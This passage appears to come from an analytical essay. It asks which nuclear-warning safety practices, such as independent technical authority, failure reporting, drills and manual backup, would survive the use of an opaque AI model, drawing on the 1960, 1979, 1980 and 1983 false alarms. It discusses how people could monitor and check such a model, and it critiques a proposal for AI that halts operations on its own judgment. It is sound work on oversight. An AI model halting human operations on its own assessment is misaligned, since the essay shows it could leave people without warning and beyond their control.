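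People have come close to combining unrelated reports in this way without a computer. Borning describes a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, when American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. A US general reportedly feared they could set off NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Software designed to find connections between reports could also link events like these, and could do so faster than people.

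Each of the Navy's practices would have had a chance to stop the error:

| Practice | In June 1980 | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent technical authority | No single office controlled the whole warning system | Could refuse a design that makes every post depend on one model |
| Objective quality evidence | The messages had no error check | A check on the inputs could catch the fault, but the model's good test scores would not |
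| Low-threshold reporting | A six-second glitch on May 28 prompted an investigation, which had not found the fault by June 3 | Could give an early warning only if the centre recorded raw inputs, since the model might smooth over a short glitch |
| Slow change with manual backup | Officers could see that the sensors were silent | Catches the error if the separate sensor display is still there |
| Deep operator knowledge | The numbers made no sense as an attack | Misses the error, because the combined picture makes sense |
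| Questioning and forceful backup | Officers telephoned NORAD, which saw no launch | NORAD's staff see the same assessment and cannot explain it |
| Drills and examination | Crews started their engines as they had practised | Speed up the wrong response, unless staff have practised with a model that is wrong |

The separate sensor display matters most. Suppose an officer initially thinks there is a one in two chance of a real attack, and that the satellites and radars would all miss 200 real missiles in only one of 1,000 attacks. If the display shows that the sensors have detected nothing, the officer's estimate should fall to about one in 1,000. Without the display, it stays at one in two. Calling the other posts would not lower it, because four copies of the same assessment provide no more evidence than one.

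This would also weaken one of the repairs officials made in 1980. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brzezinski told Carter that a permanent secure telephone link between the centres would let people override false computer warnings more quickly. The link is useful when the people on it have different information.

Another repair would work better with opaque AI. Later that June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. Under that rule, the bomber crews in the imagined case would have stayed in their barracks. The rule would stop working if officials came to accept the model's output as sensor data.

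A false alarm seven months earlier shows that a coherent picture is much harder to reject. On November 9, 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack for a test somehow fed its data into the live displays. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the screens showed the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack and the problem did not look like a local glitch. Ten fighters took off. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. According to an account in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive also states that NORAD had concluded, eight minutes after the missiles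 appeared, that an attack was under way. Borning says the whole alert lasted six minutes, so the timing is uncertain, but in both years the sensors exposed the error.

### What made Petrov doubt the computer

In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a warning of five American missiles, and the small number of missiles was not his only reason. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure that was possible in those conditions. A separate group of operators told him they had seen no missiles. But under the protocol, those operators were only a support service, and the decision had to be based on the computer's readings.

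Petrov knew the system unusually well. He was an engineer who had worked on the warning satellites, and according to an interview in the Sun Journal, he had written the emergency protocol himself. An equally curious officer would find it harder to question an opaque model, because it has no list of 28 checks to examine. Petrov's other objection, that there were too few missiles, required no knowledge of the computer. But a fluent model might have generated an explanation for the small number, for example that the five missiles were meant to destroy Moscow's command bunkers before a larger attack.

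*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The sun, the clouds and the satellite had lined up in a way the designers had not expected. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle. The paper also reports that Petrov believed investigators tried to blame him to avoid admitting that the system had been rushed into service. He was reprimanded for mistakes in his logbook. An independent technical authority might have delayed the system, and the people conducting a Navy critique might have treated the logbook mistakes as minor.

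The BBC probably overstates the risk when it calls Soviet retaliation "almost certain" if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Several command centres above his would also have judged the warning, and Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov's case is still good evidence of what an officer needs in order to doubt a warning that a machine reports with high confidence.

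### Practices that depend on understanding the machine

Deep operator knowledge works on a reactor because physical laws relate the gauge readings, so an operator can check one against another. Analysts have no such laws for determining what a model should conclude from its inputs, and what they learn about one version may be wrong after retraining. One proposed substitute is interpretability, which tries to explain how a model reaches an answer by examining its internal settings. Another is to teach analysts where the model has been wrong before, which is practical now but covers only mistakes that someone has noticed.

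Deep operator knowledge of missiles, sensors and foreign forces would be as valuable as ever, and would give analysts grounds to reject some of the model's conclusions. But it would not let them check how the model reached those conclusions.

Objective quality evidence has a similar problem, because a model's test score is a recorded fact but describes only the cases in the test. SUBSAFE's inspectors can measure the strength of a weld, the property that keeps the water out. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) traces many risks of military AI, including poor performance in unfamiliar conditions and weakness against deliberate deception, to insufficient validation. It calls for international standards, which would have to change as the technology does.

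Statistical testing can support modest claims. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine missile conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or about seven a day, all about harmless events or changes to the sensors. By the rule of three, a model would need to assess about 3,000 harmless events without a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000. At seven events a day, that would take a little over a year. Showing a false-alarm rate below one in a million would take about 1,200 years. Engineers could test the model faster on recorded events, but those might not resemble the events of a crisis. To show with the same confidence that the model misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, engineers would need to test it on about 3,000 real attacks without a miss.

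This practice therefore does not prove that a model will recognize an attack. It can still verify simpler facts, such as which version is installed and whether the data arrived intact. A check of that kind would probably have prevented the June 1980 alarm.

### Practices that need a second source

An officer who doubts a warning needs permission to say so and some evidence to compare it with. Adding a model does not affect the permission, but if the model merges the evidence, the officer can be left with nothing to check the warning against. Junior officers can then still tell a senior one to slow down, but they cannot show that the screen is wrong. A centre could keep the raw readings beside the model's assessment, or have one analyst work without seeing the assessment. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* suggests that the checklists might have helped if they had included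 the option "I don't trust this thing".

More displays also give officers more to take in, and Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. The second source should therefore be simple, like the 1980 sensor readings, which an officer could understand at a glance. Questioning and forceful backup survive, in an altered form, only if people have such a source; otherwise they would perform both practices without really checking anything.

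Low-threshold reporting needs somebody to notice a fault, record it and find the cause. In 1980, NORAD did the first two badly. It estimated that its warning equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June of that year. An AI model would make causes harder to find, since engineers may see that an output was wrong without learning why. They could still log every input and output automatically, require a report whenever the model's output conflicts with the sensor data, and look for patterns.

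Faults in ordinary hardware can also be hard to reproduce. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. NORAD could still stop using the computer that contained the chip, but engineers who find a bad answer in a model may have no separate part to remove. Failure reporting can survive if it is altered, because reports can still show how often a model goes wrong and in what conditions, even when nobody can explain why.

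Drills and examinations could still work with an opaque model, because an examiner who plants an error knows the right answer. The planted error could be a confident report of an attack that is not happening, or a simulated attack that the model fails to report. Drills would need to cover both kinds of error that automation bias causes, because telling students about the bias reduced only one of them. Staff could also stand some watches without the model to keep up their skills.

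Planting errors in a drill can itself cause a false alarm, as test data did in 1979. NORAD responded by building a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Drills can still be used with opaque AI if examiners change what they test and keep the planted data away from the live system.

### Practices that can restrain a model nobody understands

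An independent technical authority depends on expert staff, the power to refuse, and a rule that the people who want a change must prove it safe. Opacity makes a model harder for the experts to approve, but it also gives them a better reason to refuse it. They can see that its makers have not shown when it will work, even if they do not know how it will fail.

The warning system of 1980 had no comparable authority. GAO found that eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices shared the work of modernizing NORAD's computers. NORAD had to use a standard military computer that did not meet its needs, and its commander asked three times for the programme's managers to move nearer to Cheyenne Mountain, without success. GAO blamed this arrangement for delays. It traced the false alarms to procedural errors and software design, so a single authority might have prevented them, but the case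 does not prove it.

Hart and Goldwater also recommended separating the job of deciding whether the country is under attack from the job of deciding how to respond. Everyone they asked agreed, although they admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question. A technical authority could apply the same rule to software and reject any model that both assesses a warning and proposes a response.

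An authority's power to refuse a model survives, but only before the model enters service. Once an alarm has started, disregarding the model's warning carries its own risks. The authority would also need experts who are hard to hire, and it would soon lose its power if it never approved anything.

Slow change with manual backup depends on keeping the older system working and the staff in practice. This approach served NORAD well in June 1980. NORAD's first repair, a quick program change after the June 3 alarm, did not catch the same fault three days later. After the second alarm, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, although its staff lost some displays they used for detailed assessment.

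Strict control of software changes survives the move to opaque AI because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Operators can fix the version in use, run a new one beside it for months before anyone acts on the new one's output, and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. The drawback is that known flaws stay in service longer, which gives an adversary more time to find and exploit them. Commercial developers, who update their models often, may also resist these controls.

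### The verdicts together

All of these verdicts are inferences. No public study has tested any of the practices in a nuclear warning centre that uses an opaque model. The last column lists the nearest evidence:

| Practice | What it depends on | Substitute or change | Verdict | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep operator knowledge | A mechanism that people can follow | Interpretability, or teaching staff where the model has failed | Fails | Petrov's doubts about the computer's checks |
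| Objective quality evidence | A measurement of the property that matters | Statistical tests, and checks on data and versions | Fails as proof of sound judgment | Arithmetic on the number of tests needed |
| Questioning and forceful backup | Independent evidence and permission to object | A simple sensor display that bypasses the model | Survives if altered | The 1979 and 1980 alarms |
| Low-threshold reporting | People who notice faults and trace causes | Automatic records of inputs, outputs and disagreements | Survives if altered | The unrecorded errors before June 1980 |
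| Drills and examination | An examiner who knows the answer | Planted errors and watches without the model | Survives if altered | Short experiments on students |
| Independent technical authority | Expertise and the power to refuse | The makers must prove the model safe for its task | Survives, before installation | SUBSAFE's certification of hulls, pipes and valves |
| Slow change with manual backup | An older system that still works | Fixed versions and long parallel trials | Survives | NORAD's switch to its backup computer |

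The verdicts mostly match the expectation that reporting, slow change and the authority to refuse would survive best, and that practices that rely on understanding the mechanism would survive worst. The same reasoning produced both the expectation and the verdicts, so their agreement is weak support for either. Reporting does less well than expected because it loses much of its value when nobody can identify the causes of the reported problems.

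The officers who rejected the 1980 alarm could do so without knowing about the faulty chip because they had a second display that did not depend on it. A warning centre might therefore be able to use a model that nobody understands, as long as staff have other evidence that the model cannot suppress. The model would save them little time, though, because they would have to confirm every alarm separately.

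### People and sensors are opaque too

One reply is that warning officers have always relied on things they cannot explain. Nobody can trace a colleague's judgment through the brain, and few analysts could describe the electronics of an infrared satellite. If a well-tested model makes fewer mistakes than either, rejecting it for being opaque seems odd.

The history of false alarms gives this reply some support. On October 5, 1960, NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which, Borning writes, nobody had thought about when specifying the system. Readable software and known physics did not prevent that error or the one in 1983. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses the possibility that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. A model trained on many years of reflections, moonrises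 and garbled messages might have rejected the false alarms of 1960, 1980 and 1983.

But engineers understood those systems well enough to repair them. They could work out that sunlight had reached the satellite at a particular angle, then choose a second angle from which the same reflection was impossible. With an opaque model, they could train it on the 1983 data and confirm that it now rejected that reflection, but they would find it much harder to show that it would reject the next unusual one.

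A second opinion from a colleague is also worth having because two analysts with different training often make different mistakes, while two copies of a model make the same one. Colleagues can also ask an analyst what would change his or her mind, and compare the answer with what they have seen over years of working together. This is an advantage of degree, since people do give false reasons for their judgments.

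Interpretability could change several verdicts if it could reliably show which evidence produced an alarm. An officer who could see that an attack warning rested entirely on one data link, with nothing from the satellites, would have the clue that mattered in the 1980 false alarm. This requires much less than a full explanation of the model, and designers could provide part of it today by keeping each sensor's contribution separate. Statistical testing may already be enough for a filter that removes harmless events but keeps the original data visible, but there is too little data to test a model that judges whether a war has begun.

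### A Rickover for AI

In *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, published in War on the Rocks, Navy officers Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez asked why the Navy had no single person answerable for AI. They proposed an officer who would report to the head of the Navy and have authority over the programme's structure, training and staff. Military officials would oversee the systems, not the companies that build them. Operators would study the basic theory, learn to reject "blind trust of algorithms", and earn special pay, as reactor operators do. Jimenez was a nuclear submarine officer, and most of these ideas come from Naval Reactors.

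The proposal is mainly a plan to get AI weapons into the fleet faster. Rickover also wanted his project to succeed, and he made safety a condition of its success, but he was working with a machine his engineers could specify and take apart. An office that had to deliver AI weapons and also judge whether a model was fit for nuclear warning would have a reason to approve the model. SUBSAFE is a better pattern for that decision because its technical authority can reject a submarine without giving up a project of its own.

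The need for expertise is another obstacle. Yang's *Rickover's Lessons* describes how Rickover built his programme's expertise almost from nothing. New engineers had to plan 854 hours of study, and a school at Oak Ridge soon produced about 100 graduates a year. Rickover placed his own representatives at contractors' sites and forbade them to dine with the people they were watching. When private companies could not produce enough zirconium, a metal that encases reactor fuel, he had one of his programme's laboratories develop the production process with a government bureau before industry took over.

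A government AI office could copy the school and the representatives. It could probably build a narrow filter for missile tracks itself. Matching the largest commercial models would be far harder, so the office would depend on companies that know more about those models than it does. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* suggests that outside AI researchers could help by setting criteria and checking makers' claims, though it favors banning or tightly limiting AI advice on nuclear strategy.

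### Dietterich's combined organization

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich drew on research into high-reliability organizations in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argued that in high-risk work the people and the AI must together form such an organization. This requires both a careful team and a reliable model whose behavior the team can predict.

Dietterich started from the research tradition's list of good habits, which includes seeking several interpretations of an event and practising improvisation. He argued that, to fit in with these habits, AI should watch for anomalies and near misses, including its own. It should also combine several different models, in case one has a serious flaw, and people should be able to understand the AI's structure and predict its behaviour.

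An opaque model fails that last condition by definition. Using several models helps only if their errors differ, and models trained on the same simulated attacks could easily make the same mistake. Dietterich proposes these ideas as research directions and reports no test of them.

He also proposed that AI should monitor the team for overconfidence, inattention and complacency, with the power to halt operations. That could work in a reactor control room or on a flight deck, where stopping is usually safe. In a warning centre, software that halted operations because the staff seemed overconfident could leave the country without warning of an attack. It could more safely alert a supervisor, who would need a way to judge whether the software was right.

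Dietterich's most useful rule for nuclear warning is that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. His example is face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events. It caught 234 wanted people but also gave 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought a police force could still use it reliably if people carefully checked each match. He could not imagine reliable use by an officer who gets a match from a body camera while confronting someone believed to be armed.

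When analysts at a warning centre are sorting harmless events on an ordinary day, they have time to check the model against the sensors and can tolerate many false alarms. During an apparent attack they have a few minutes, and by Dietterich's rule they should not rely on any model whose alarm they cannot check in that time.
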